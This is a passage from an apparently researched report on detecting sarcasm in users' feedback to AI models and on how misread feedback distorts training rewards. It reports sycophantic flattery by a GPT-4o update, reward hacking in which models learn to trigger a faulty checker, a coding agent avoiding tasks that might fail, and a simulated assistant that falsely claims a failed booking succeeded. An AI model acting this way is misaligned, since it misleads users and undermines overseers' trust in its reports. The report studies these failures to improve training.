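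| Model | Fine-tuned on such comments? | Accuracy | Sarcastic comments recognised | Sincere comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | No | 50% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | No | 60% | 98% | 78% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | No | 70% | 89% | 49% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | No | 72% | 80% | 37% |
| GPT-3, largest version (2020) | Yes | 81% | 80% | 18% |
| Llama-2-13b (July 2023) | Yes | 83.5% | 83% | 16% |

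Without training for the task, GPT-4 labelled sincere comments as sarcastic far too often, and its June version did so for almost half of them. GPT-3.5 made the opposite mistake and treated nearly every comment as sincere, although its March release had reached 59% accuracy with the same prompt. A commercial model's interpretation of feedback could therefore change from one release to the next, so developers who rely on one should retest it each time.

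The fine-tuned Llama-2 matched the average person, who got 83% right, while a majority vote of five people got 85%. This match is less impressive because an older program that only counted single words and pairs of neighbouring words reached 77%, well ahead of zero-shot GPT-4. Tagged political sarcasm must therefore contain many recurring phrases. Most sarcasm on Reddit is also untagged. Gole and Miranskyy cite an estimate that correctly tagged sarcasm makes up 0.25% of the full collection and untagged sarcasm 2.0%.

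Some of the remaining errors came from missing knowledge. Under the headline "Morgan Freeman endorses Clinton", one user wrote "I'm officially an atheist now". Llama-2 classified this as sincere, apparently missing the link to Freeman's role as God in a film. Other errors were largely due to the dataset's labels. The reply "ummmm, awesome!" seems sarcastic, but the dataset counts it as sincere because its author hadn't added a sarcasm tag.

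All of these systems date from 2023 or earlier and are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* tested a somewhat newer one, GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on two collections of forum debates and one of tweets. GPT-4.1-mini's zero-shot accuracy averaged 73%, slightly above the 72% of a fine-tuned BERT. A more elaborate system built on GPT-4.1-mini reached 75.0%, and using the full-sized GPT-4.1 instead gave 75.1%.

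The larger model did not improve the result, and the test data may explain why. Many of these messages have no surrounding conversation, and at least some of the labels are wrong. A more capable model can't recover missing facts or predict labels that make no sense, so newer models may not score much higher on these tests even if they understand sarcasm better.

### Praise with no visible clue

The same elaborate system classified "A truly charming publication" as sincere because it rated the situation as positive as the wording, although it had no information about the situation. One of its components has to generate a plausible setting from the sentence alone. For a lone sentence of praise, the most plausible setting is one that deserves praise, so the generated setting appears to confirm that the praise is sincere. Another component rated the writer's likelihood of being sarcastic at only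 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A detector of this kind compares a message with a setting it generates from the message's own words. It can still catch sarcasm that names the bad event, such as "Brilliant, you deleted the wrong file", because deleting the wrong file is plainly bad. For "Perfect, exactly what I needed today", it would probably generate a setting in which the work went well, and so miss the sarcasm.

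A mismatch between wording and situation was a weak sign of sarcasm, even when the system found one. It appeared in 28.6% of the messages the system got wrong and 24.5% of those it got right. Exaggeration, jokes and lies can also produce a mismatch. Accuracy fell most when the researchers removed the estimate of the writer's intention, which suggests that language models detect more than a simple reversal of positive and negative.

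### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Studies conflict on whether asking a model to reason before it answers improves sarcasm detection. GPT-4.1-mini averaged between 70% and 72% with three prompts that made it work through contradictions and other cues, compared with 73% for a plain question. Yet the study that introduced those prompts reported improvements on four datasets, for models including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Schmitt and colleagues found that the best method depended on the model. GPT-4o-mini did best when the prompt included a few solved examples, while step-by-step reasoning improved irony detection in Gemini 1.5 Flash by up to 46%.

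Prompts based on theories of irony look more promising. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) tested prompts that briefly summarized either Grice's theory or Relevance Theory, Sperber and Wilson's general account of communication, and told the model to reason accordingly. The test had 520 problems about implied meaning, each with a short story and a question about what a character meant. The prompt with Grice's theory improved the accuracy of every model tested, by up to 9.6 percentage points over the better of two ordinary prompts. The most notable gains were on the 125 irony problems, where GPT-4o rose from below human accuracy to about the human level.

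Naming the theory without summarizing it also helped larger models a little. Sato and colleagues suspect that Grice's theory did better than its rival because it appears more often in the models' training data, so the experiment doesn't show which theory is correct.

The stories may explain why reasoning helped here but not with GPT-4.1-mini, because they describe what has happened and so give the model facts to reason from. With an isolated sentence, the model has to make up the facts, and a longer chain of reasoning gives it more chances to get them wrong. An assistant's conversation log is closer to the stories, at least when the failure appears in it. However, the overall accuracies don't separate missed irony from false alarms, which matters because Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues' prompts about irony made a model doubt sincere remarks.

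### Voice and video

Software that can hear and see has so far had only a small advantage in detecting sarcasm, even though people often signal it with a flat voice, a drawn-out word or a roll of the eyes. In *SarcasmReasoner*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models that accept text, sound and video together. They used MUStARD++, a set of 1,202 clips from English-language television, half of them sarcastic, and 2,705 clips of Chinese stand-up comedy. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for sarcastic and sincere clips. Guessing would score about 50%.

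| System | English clips | Chinese clips |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal, zero-shot | 50.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, zero-shot | 54.6% | 52.2% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6, zero-shot | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, zero-shot with reasoning | 63.1% | 64.5% |
| Support vector machine (an older kind of classifier), trained on the clips | 70.1% | 73.7% |
| SarcasmReasoner, trained on the clips | 72.1% | 77.1% |

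The best zero-shot model was 7 points behind an older classifier on the English clips and 9 points behind on the Chinese ones. Qwen3-Omni scored 2 to 3 points higher with reasoning than in its ordinary mode. All the zero-shot models are open and modest in size, so the strongest commercial models might do better. SarcasmReasoner led the older classifier on the English clips by only two percentage points, or roughly four of the about 180 clips in the test set.

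A model's explanation of its answer can be unreliable even when the answer is right. Li and colleagues point out that such models sometimes cite a mocking tone or an eye roll that isn't in the clip. To discourage this, they trained a second model to check whether the evidence was there and rewarded SarcasmReasoner for evidence that passed. When human judges compared the visual evidence given for the English clips, they preferred SarcasmReasoner's in 55% of comparisons and that of a version trained without the check in 14%, with the rest ties. The same training made the model better at detecting sarcasm but also more likely to label sincere clips sarcastic.

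The clearest test of voice assistants is in *ParaS2S* (2025). Yang, Tu and colleagues generated sentences whose words could be sincere or sarcastic, and used speech software to say each one both ways. Some are feedback to an assistant, such as "It looks like you've outdone yourself with these answers!" The assistant should accept the sincere version as a compliment and ask what was wrong after the sarcastic one. An automatic judge scored the spoken replies from 1 to 5, with these results for sarcasm:

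| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Transcribes the speech and ignores tone | 3.01 |
| Kimi-Audio | 2.67 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.94 |
| GPT-4o audio preview | 2.96 |
| LLaMa-Omni 2 | 3.16 |
| Gemini | 3.26 |
| Kimi-Audio after training on tone | 4.54 |
| Receives the correct tone as a label | 4.79 |

Yang and colleagues explain that models often scored near 3 because they gave much the same reply to both versions, which earned a 5 for one and a 1 for the other. Most of the commercial and open models were therefore about as good at detecting sarcasm as a system that works from a transcript, without the audio. Human judges gave lower scores than the automatic judge, rating three of the speech models between 2.3 and 2.6.

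Training on tone greatly improved Kimi-Audio's score, so the skill can be learned. But speech software generated the sarcastic speech used in both training and testing, and it may make sarcasm more obvious than people do. The benchmark's real recordings cover emotions but not sarcasm.

A company that stores only transcripts of voice conversations does not keep the user's tone of voice. A sincere "outdone yourself" and a sarcastic one are identical in a transcript, so no text-based detector can tell them apart without looking at the answer the user was commenting on.

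### Varieties of English and other languages

Sarcasm also depends on habits that readers from another country may not share. Oprea and Magdy describe an earlier study in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had already labelled. Labellers disagreed more across nationalities than within them. The Indian linguists also disagreed among themselves more than the Americans had, so training in linguistics did not make up for the unfamiliar cultural setting. Author-labelled data has a geographic slant too, as 97% of iSarcasm's contributors came from the United Kingdom or the United States.

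*The Register Gap* (Achi, 2026) reports a small test of how models interpret Nigerian public discourse. Each item consists of a remark and a description of the situation. In one pair of items, the Nigerian Pidgin remark "You don try well well" is warm praise at a graduation but a sarcastic complaint to a mechanic who has just returned a car for the third time with the fault still there. With no special guidance, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged whether a remark was ironic in 28 of 29 cases. It identified the speaker's intention in 8 of the 10 cases where that intention contradicted the literal wording.

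Those results are much better than models get on isolated sentences, probably because of the descriptions, which Achi acknowledges are richer than the context in real social media posts. The same model could tell Standard English, Nigerian English, Pidgin and mixed speech apart only a third of the time, which is a handicap if speakers signal sarcasm by switching to Pidgin. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are generally more capable, had lower overall scores, though those scores also cover matters such as the best public-relations response. The test is useful as an illustration but too small to rank models. It has only 30 items, all of which Achi wrote and labelled while developing a commercial product based on the framework.

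Training in one language carries over only partly to another. A model that Li and colleagues trained on the English television clips scored 69% on English and 60% on Chinese. A model trained on the Chinese comedy clips scored 70% on Chinese and 64% on English. Training on both left the Chinese score about the same and lowered the English score to 65%. The two sets also differ in more than language, since a sitcom character mocking a friend uses sarcasm differently from a comedian addressing an audience.

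If an assistant has users around the world, a sarcasm detector's average score could hide large differences between groups. The detector might work well for Americans but regularly misclassify messages from Nigerians, and the developer would not notice without testing each group separately.

### How much does it help to know the speaker?

Some people are sarcastic far more often than others, so a user's history should help a detector. In *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019), Oprea and Magdy tried to predict whether a tweet was sarcastic from its author's earlier tweets alone. On tweets labelled by hashtag, their best model reached an F1 of 0.922, compared with 0.863 for a leading detector that used the tweet but no information about its author.

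This evidence for using an author's history depends on how the tweets were labelled. On tweets labelled by readers, the same method scored only 0.478, and the best method of this kind scored 0.546. When Oprea and Magdy relabelled these tweets by their hashtags, the scores rose to around 0.8. An author's history helps predict what the author intends but is little help in predicting how a stranger will react.

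Another reason for caution is that a model given only someone's history will give much the same answer for everything that person writes at around the same time. It can identify people who often tag their tweets as sarcastic, but it can't separate their serious tweets from their sarcastic ones. A developer who reads "Thanks, exactly what I needed" has to make that distinction, because even a habitually sarcastic user is sometimes grateful.

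Combining the history with the tweet is therefore the more relevant test. It raised F1 from 0.863 to 0.934 on the hashtag labels and from 0.711 to 0.739 on the readers' labels. The set labelled by readers had only 62 tweets, so the smaller gain may be due to chance. An assistant could use a user's history to make a starting estimate, then confirm or correct it from the conversation, but new users have no history, and some users won't want the assistant to keep one.

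### From benchmark scores to feedback

A developer can't conclude from 83.5% accuracy on political comments that software will misread 16.5% of sarcastic replies to an assistant. Most of these benchmarks are about half sarcasm. Sarcasm usually makes up 8% to 12% of ordinary conversation, according to earlier research that Jang and Frassinelli cite. The share may well be lower in messages to an assistant, since many of those are just the next instruction.

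Accuracy on a balanced test is a poor guide to how many warnings will be wrong when sarcasm is rare, because false alarms come from the sincere messages. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 follow-ups are sarcastic, and that the detectors make errors at the same rates as on Reddit. The fine-tuned Llama-2 would catch about 17 of the 20 but also flag about 156 sincere messages, so roughly nine out of ten of its warnings would be wrong. GPT-4's June 2023 version would catch 18 and flag 476 sincere ones.

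Benchmark sarcasm is often about politicians, television characters or the writer's own life, and understanding it can require outside knowledge, such as a fact about Morgan Freeman's career. Sarcastic feedback is about the assistant's work, so the relevant facts are mostly in the request and the response, which should make it easier to detect. But people who are sarcastic in public usually want an audience to notice, so they may signal it more clearly than someone writing privately to a chatbot.

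The biggest potential advantage is that the log contains the response the user is reacting to. A one-word reply, for example, shows that "Thanks for the detailed answer" is sarcastic. Evidence that software uses such context well is mixed. Adding the situation improved Jang and Frassinelli's detectors by only 0.01 to 0.03, though those were older models and the researchers had simply joined the two texts. Saito and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was worse at detecting dissatisfaction in general when it was given the assistant's response. Context also helps only if it reveals the failure, and the formulas may never appear in the spreadsheet log.

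Benchmarks also include an explicit question about whether a message is sarcastic, but instructions for reading feedback usually don't. In this respect, a benchmark score better reflects whether a model can detect sarcasm than whether it will do so by default.

None of these studies measured sarcasm in real chat logs. The closest is Yang and colleagues' set of spoken remarks, some of which are aimed at an assistant, but software generated both the text and the speech. A developer would need to know how often users are sarcastic towards an assistant and how often the software that reads their replies detects it, and these studies provide neither figure.

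## What does a misread sarcastic reply do to the reward?

If software misreads sarcasm as praise equally often for all responses, better responses still score higher on average, but by a smaller margin. However, some failures probably attract more sarcasm than others, in which case a worse response can outscore a better one. The figures in the worked examples below are illustrative.

### Equal flip rates

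Suppose that everyone who receives a response replies with a verdict on it. Let *s* be the chance that the response satisfies the user. The flip rate *a* is the share of negative replies that software records as positive, and *b* is the share of positive replies that it records as negative. A positive reading comes either from a satisfied user whom the software understood or from a dissatisfied one whom it misread, so

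*P*(positive reading) = *s*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*)*a* = *a* + *s*(1 − *a* − *b*).

With *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.05, a response that satisfies 80% of users gets 78% positive readings, and one that satisfies 60% gets 61%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 17 because the formula multiplies every difference in *s* by 1 − *a* − *b*, here 0.85. The responses keep the same order as long as *a* + *b* is below 1. At 1, they all get the same share of positive readings, and above 1 the order reverses.

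More data does not remove the distortion. A developer with a million replies would know very precisely that the first response gets 78% positive readings, but would be no closer to the true 80%. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* by training a reward model on a single pair of responses, one of which was always better, for 5,000 steps with 4,096 labels in each. The model's probability that the better response was better settled at about 80% when 20% of the labels were wrong, and at about 60% when 40% were wrong. More data does help a developer detect the smaller gap. In the example above, detecting a 17-point gap as reliably as a 20-point gap would take about 40% more replies.

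Many reinforcement learning methods produce several responses to the same request and reward each one for how far its score exceeds the group's average. Subtracting the average removes *a*, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automated rewards. This leaves the true difference between the responses, multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this kind of training mathematically. In their analysis, errors slow learning but accuracy keeps rising if *a* + *b* is below 1. Above 1, the model learns to give wrong answers. They found the same turning point when they used deliberately corrupted rewards to train a small language model to write Python programs.

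Training time is limited in practice, so slower learning can mean a worse model. According to Gupta and Joshi, the Python model scored 20.8 with accurate rewards. When the two error rates added up to 0.7, it scored 16.0 if most errors rejected correct programs and 14.6 if most accepted faulty ones. Reading sarcasm as praise is like accepting a faulty program, so it may be the slightly more harmful kind of error.

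Low error rates can do very little damage. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write programs and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of responses to the same problem. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% reached with accurate rewards, though the uncertainty was more than one point. Losses became substantial at 40%.

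Reversing results for individual responses did more harm than errors affecting whole groups. At a 10% error rate, the final score was 86.3% with individual errors and 88.3% with group errors. Only two training runs had individual errors, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But misread sarcasm is closer to individual errors, because each reply concerns one response.

Preserving the order isn't enough if a developer compares the reward with a fixed threshold. For example, Cursor's simplified payoffs make a code suggestion worthwhile when more than one user in four would accept it. Suppose a developer used the same payoffs for written replies, with *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0. If a suggestion satisfied one user in six, 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ 6 = 25% of replies would be read as positive. The assistant would therefore make suggestions even when only slightly more than one user in six wanted them.

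### When some failures attract more sarcasm

Now suppose *a* depends on the response. Response A satisfies 50% of users, and the rest rarely mock it because its failures are dull. Response B satisfies only 40%, but its failures are absurd and draw many sarcastic replies. The software never misreads sincere praise, so *b* = 0.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Users satisfied (*s*) | 50% | 40% |
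| Complaints read as praise (*a*) | 5% | 25% |
| Positive readings | 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.95 = 52.5% | 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 55% |

When the developer misreads sarcastic replies, the worse response gets the higher reward, and training on these rewards would favour it. Collecting more replies would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

To find the general condition, we can rewrite the share of positive readings as *s* + *e*, where *e* = *a*(1 − *s*) − *bs*. This *e* is the false praise a response gains minus the real praise it loses. If A is the better response, B still scores higher when

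*e*(B) − *e*(A) > *s*(A) − *s*(B).

In the example, B gains 15 points of false praise (25% of its 60% failures) and A gains 2.5. The difference of 12.5 points is larger than A's true lead of 10, so B scores higher. When two responses are almost equally good, a much smaller difference in flip rates is enough to reverse their order. For example, if they satisfy 80% and 79% of users, flip rates of 5% and 10% respectively will do so.

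The same formula suggests that sarcasm alone is unlikely to make a model fail every time. A response that satisfies nobody gets a share of positive readings equal to *a*, so it would beat response A only if the software misread more than 52.5% of its complaints. A gradual shift towards somewhat worse responses is more plausible.

Flip rates might also differ for reasons other than absurdity. An assistant that announces "Your spreadsheet is now perfect!" gives a disappointed user something to echo sarcastically. And if software can recognise sarcasm only when the failure appears in the conversation, it will misread more complaints about hidden failures, such as the overwritten formulas. Training would then penalise visible mistakes more than hidden ones. Both effects are hypotheses, but they would matter more than differences between topics or users, because responses to the same request keep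 their ranking if they all have the same flip rate.

Experiments with automatically checked answers show how much a model can exploit a checker's errors once it finds which responses the checker misjudges. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built errors into the program that checked the answers. Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word.

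When the word that triggered the checker's errors was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and still calculated correctly most of the time, but its accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model wrote Python-like code followed by a made-up result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. Accuracy could collapse even if the checker made few errors at first, because the error rate rose as the model learned to trigger them. A low average flip rate before training is therefore only weak evidence that training will be safe.

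Misread sarcasm gives the model a much weaker incentive than these words did, because the checker accepted every answer containing such a word, while the software in the example misreads only a quarter of the complaints about response B. Gupta and Joshi note that the model did not learn to exploit a word that worked only half the time.

Mistakes in the other direction did less damage, but they also changed the model's behaviour. When the checker rejected correct answers in English, the model began to answer in Chinese. Software that classifies delighted swearing as a complaint might similarly train an assistant to avoid responses that please users who swear.

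### Rare praise

Even a low flip rate can make much of the recorded praise false when sincere praise is rare. Suppose that, among 1,000 replies, 50 are sincere praise, 300 are complaints and 650 are neutral. Thirty of the complaints are sarcastic, and the literal reader records them as praise. Its flip rate is only 10%, but 30 of the 80 positives it records (37.5%) are false.

Now suppose the developer checks apparent praise with a sarcasm detector that catches 70% of the sarcasm and wrongly rejects 10% of the sincere praise. Everything it rejects counts as a complaint. (Real detectors' error rates vary widely, depending on where the messages come from.)

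| | Literal reading | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere praise recorded as praise | 50 | 45 |
| Sarcasm recorded as praise | 30 | 9 |
| False share of recorded praise | 37.5% | 16.7% |
| Complaints recorded as complaints | 270 | 291 |
| Praise recorded as complaints | 0 | 5 |
| False share of recorded complaints | 0% | 1.7% |

If the developer fine-tunes a model on the praised responses, more than a third of the examples are failures without the detector, and one in six are failures with it. The recorded complaints are mislabeled much less often. Under a literal reading, a developer who trains only on complaints loses the 30 sarcastic ones, but the other 270 are all real.

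Misread sarcasm is a bigger problem when sincere praise is rarer. In the WildChat sample that Peng and colleagues sorted, 1% of follow-ups were positive and 17% were negative. If those were the true shares and a tenth of the negative follow-ups were sarcastic, a system that took sarcasm literally would record 10 sincere positives and 17 false ones per 1,000 follow-ups, so 63% of the apparent praise would be false.

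Counting praise without comparing it with complaints can make a worse product look better. Suppose an update annoys 100 users who would otherwise have sent neutral replies, and 10 of them respond with sarcasm that is recorded as praise. Recorded praise rises from 80 to 90. A developer who also checked praise as a share of all recorded praise and complaints would see it fall from 23% to 20%.

Pang and colleagues' joy signal for BlenderBot has this weakness, because it rewards joyful replies without subtracting anything for complaints.

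### The wrong sign or the wrong target

A positive or negative label also leaves out what the user was reacting to. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2021) splits each message into a sentiment and a target. In the study's game, a learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Only a teacher could see the values, and the teacher sent the learner messages after each round. The researchers first observed 104 pairs of people, then built software to take the learner's place.

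The researchers' simplest software used VADER, a sentiment tool based on word lists, and rescaled its output to a range of −30 to 30. Separate rules identified the target. Here are some of the messages, with the readings the researchers give.

| Message | Sentiment | Target |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep it up excellent" | +17 | What the learner just did |
| "Not a good move" | −10 | What the learner just did |
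| "Top left would have been better" | +17 | The objects in the top left corner |
| "I think Yellow is bad" | −16 | Yellow objects |

The software then estimated how much the teacher valued each kind of object. It assumed that

sentiment = *f₁w₁* + *f₂w₂* + ... + noise,

where *wₖ* is the value of the *k*-th kind of object and *fₖ* is that kind's share of the target. The learner began with an estimate of 0 for every value and revised the estimates after each message.

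Suppose the learner collects only yellow circles, which the teacher dislikes, and the teacher sarcastically writes "Keep it up excellent". If the learner takes this literally, its estimate of the value of yellow circles rises from 0 to 16.7 under Sumers and colleagues' settings (a variance of 25 for the initial estimates and 0.5 for the noise). If the teacher then writes "Not a good move" about the same choice, the estimate falls only to 3.5, which is still positive. If the learner had scored the first message as −17, the estimate after both messages would have been −13.4.

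A sarcastic reply that names the failure can do more harm when it is misread as praise. If a system reads "Brilliant, you deleted the wrong file" as sincere, it rewards the deletion specifically and learns that the user likes having that file deleted. Misreading the vaguer "Perfect" would spread the false credit over everything the assistant did, including the correct removal of duplicate rows.

Applying feedback to the wrong target can do similar damage, even without sarcasm. If the software thinks "Top left would have been better" is about what the learner just did, it treats the comment as positive and rewards the choice the teacher was criticising. If it applies a complaint about missing formulas to the whole spreadsheet response, it also discourages the learner from removing duplicates.

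Some replies need a positive label for one part of the response and a negative label for another, such as "Nice work on the duplicates, but the formulas are gone." Liu and colleagues' labelling rules do not allow a message to be both positive and negative. A labeller who marks this one as negative would be right about the response as a whole, but would not record that the user liked how it handled the duplicates.

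Sumers and colleagues also built a "pragmatic" learner, which assigned neutral wording a positive sentiment of +15. This made sense in the game, because a teacher who wrote only "pink circles" usually meant that pink circles were good. The learner also assumed that objects the teacher didn't mention were less valuable. With new human teachers, it earned 42.8% of the maximum score on average, compared with 34.7% for the literal version and 44.3% for human learners, who could see their scores. But the same default would be harmful in an assistant, where it would count a neutrally worded message like "Is there a way to get this morning's version back?" as approval.

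### Missed complaints

Software that records this question as neutral makes a smaller mistake. Suppose praise earns +1, a complaint −1 and a neutral reply 0. A complaint that software misses raises the reward from −1 to 0, while one that it reverses raises the reward to +1, so a reversal distorts the reward twice as much. If the software misses a share *m* of complaints and makes no other mistakes, the average reward is

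*s* − (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*).

If it reverses a share *a* instead, the average is

*s* − (1 − *s*)(1 − 2*a*).

Suppose the software misses the 5% of complaints about response A and the 25% about response B that it previously reversed. A's average reward is now 0.025 and B's is −0.05, so A, the better response, scores higher. With reversals, the averages were 0.05 and 0.10, so B scored higher. If the rates for A stay at 5%, B scores higher than A when the software reverses more than 21% of the complaints about B, or when it misses more than 37.5% of them.

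But indirect complaints may be much more common than sarcastic ones. If the software reads 30 out of 300 complaints as praise and misses another 120, the missed complaints raise the total reward by 120 and the misread ones by 60. The missed ones do relatively little harm if they are spread evenly across responses. They could do more if, for example, users hint politely when an assistant sounds friendly and complain bluntly when it sounds curt. Training would then reward a friendly tone even if the work was no better.

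If the developer trains only on complaints, a reversal does no more harm than a miss, because either one just removes an example.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers have studied wrong labels most directly by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in preference pairs. Misread replies could produce such swaps. Suppose a developer shows responses A and B to different users and creates a pair whenever the reply to one is read as positive and the reply to the other as negative. A would win 60% of these pairs if every reply were read correctly, but 47.5% with the flip rates in the example.

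Gao, Alon and Metzler's *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), an early systematic study, trained small models to write summaries and answer in dialogues. A separate reward model defined which response was better, so the researchers knew exactly how many labels were wrong. They measured the win rate, which is how often the trained model's output beats the output of the same model before preference training. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising that share by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The win rate was still above 50% with 45% of labels wrong, but fell below 50% when the labels were random.

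The slow initial decline fits the formula. If software flips both kinds of label at the same rate, the difference between responses shrinks to 60% of its original size when 20% of labels are wrong, and to 20% when 40% are wrong.

Wang, Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models trained with DPO. The table gives win rates as judged by GPT-5.

| Model and task | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
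|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

The original datasets already contained mistakes, so the true error rates were higher than those in the column headings. All four models still improved on their starting points. But when the researchers trained a reward model on the dialogue data and then used it for reinforcement learning, Qwen's win rate fell from 55.0% to 54.0% with 20% of labels flipped, and to 48.5% with 40% flipped. At 40%, training made responses worse slightly more often than it made them better. Developers can partly correct for flipped labels by changing the training formula.

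The main danger of sarcasm is that it may cause more errors for some responses than for others, which random flips don't capture. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) made the chance of a flip depend on features of the two responses, such as their length. They used DPO to train Pythia-1B, a small model, on a dialogue dataset in which good and bad responses differ clearly. The trained model's win rate against the model it started from was 87.0% with no added flips, but fell to 34.1% when only 10% of the labels were flipped.

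The damage was much less visible in another common test. The model's implied preferences still favoured the better response in 93.5% of correctly labelled pairs, down from 98.9%, so a developer who checked only this figure might think the training had gone well.

This is the most alarming result, but it may not be typical. On UltraFeedback, a more varied dataset, the same model's win rate was 67.0% with no flips, 60.1% with 10% of labels flipped, 56.4% with 20% and 64.7% with 30%. More wrong labels shouldn't help, so some of these changes are probably due to chance or quirks of the training. Xu and colleagues' main results also don't include random flips at the same rates, so it's hard to tell how much of the damage came from the pattern of the flips.

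Wang, Liu and colleagues compared random label flips with patterned ones, which were more common when the two responses had similar scores. For Qwen-3-1.7B on dialogue, the win rate was 68.7% with 20% patterned flips and 56.4% with 40%, close to the results for random flips. But a mistake about two nearly equal responses does little harm. If users are most sarcastic about the worst failures, software that misreads sarcasm will tend to reverse labels where the difference in quality is largest.

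## What has gone wrong in products trained on user reactions?

In the best-documented failures, developers interpreted users' reactions correctly, but users liked responses that flattered them, or the model could earn reward without doing better work. No published report shows that sarcasm reversed the reward of a language model in use. In the closest case, which is older, Facebook's news feed counted an angry reaction to a post in the post's favour.

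| Product | Signal | What the company took it to mean | Result | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2025) | Thumbs up or down | The response was good or bad | Flattery and agreement | Poor target |
| Meta AI (2025) | Heart reactions | The user was satisfied | A bubbly tone and needless goodbyes | Poor target and a loophole |
| Composer (2026) | Users' responses to its work | The work was good or bad | Avoidance of tasks that might fail | Loopholes |
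| Facebook's news feed (2017–2020) | Emoji reactions | People valued the post | More posts that made people angry | Misread reactions |

### GPT-4o and flattery

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Lecture 9* of a course on training models with human feedback, Lambert gives the example of a user who reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet", to which GPT-4o replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

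The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also give a thumbs-up to a response because it agrees with them. No software had to interpret the ratings, and most users presumably meant them. The ratings accurately showed what pleased people, which is not always what is true or good for them.

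The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift. Lambert blames the ratings more directly, saying they overpowered the primary rewards. OpenAI's account includes no comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so we can't tell how much of the change they caused.

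A reward can tip the balance without being the largest one. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid response 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while the ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid response wins by 0.76 to 0.74. At 30%, the flattering response wins by the same margin. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights.)

OpenAI's pre-launch tests didn't reveal the problem, partly because they measured the same preferences. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with those of users who have the old one. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumb ratings, choices between two responses and patterns of use, so a model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well. The model also did well in automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy.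 Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

After two days of monitoring usage and feedback, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, and then restored the earlier version of the model. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good, but it did not say that it would stop using thumb ratings as a reward.

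Chatbot flattery was not limited to this update. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses conversations from people who had gone through delusional spirals, and 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user. But these conversations probably contain more flattery than most because they come from people who were harmed, and they don't show whether training on user feedback caused it.

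### Earlier warnings from simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on approval could teach a model much worse habits than flattery. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, and had language models play the users. According to the paper's shorter online version, the simulated users scored responses out of ten, and the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on these with KTO, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

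In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly if the assistant mentioned an error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded and to discourage the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users who thanked it for a non-existent ticket would have been sincere, like Kongsilp's simulated customers who couldn't see whether a task was done.

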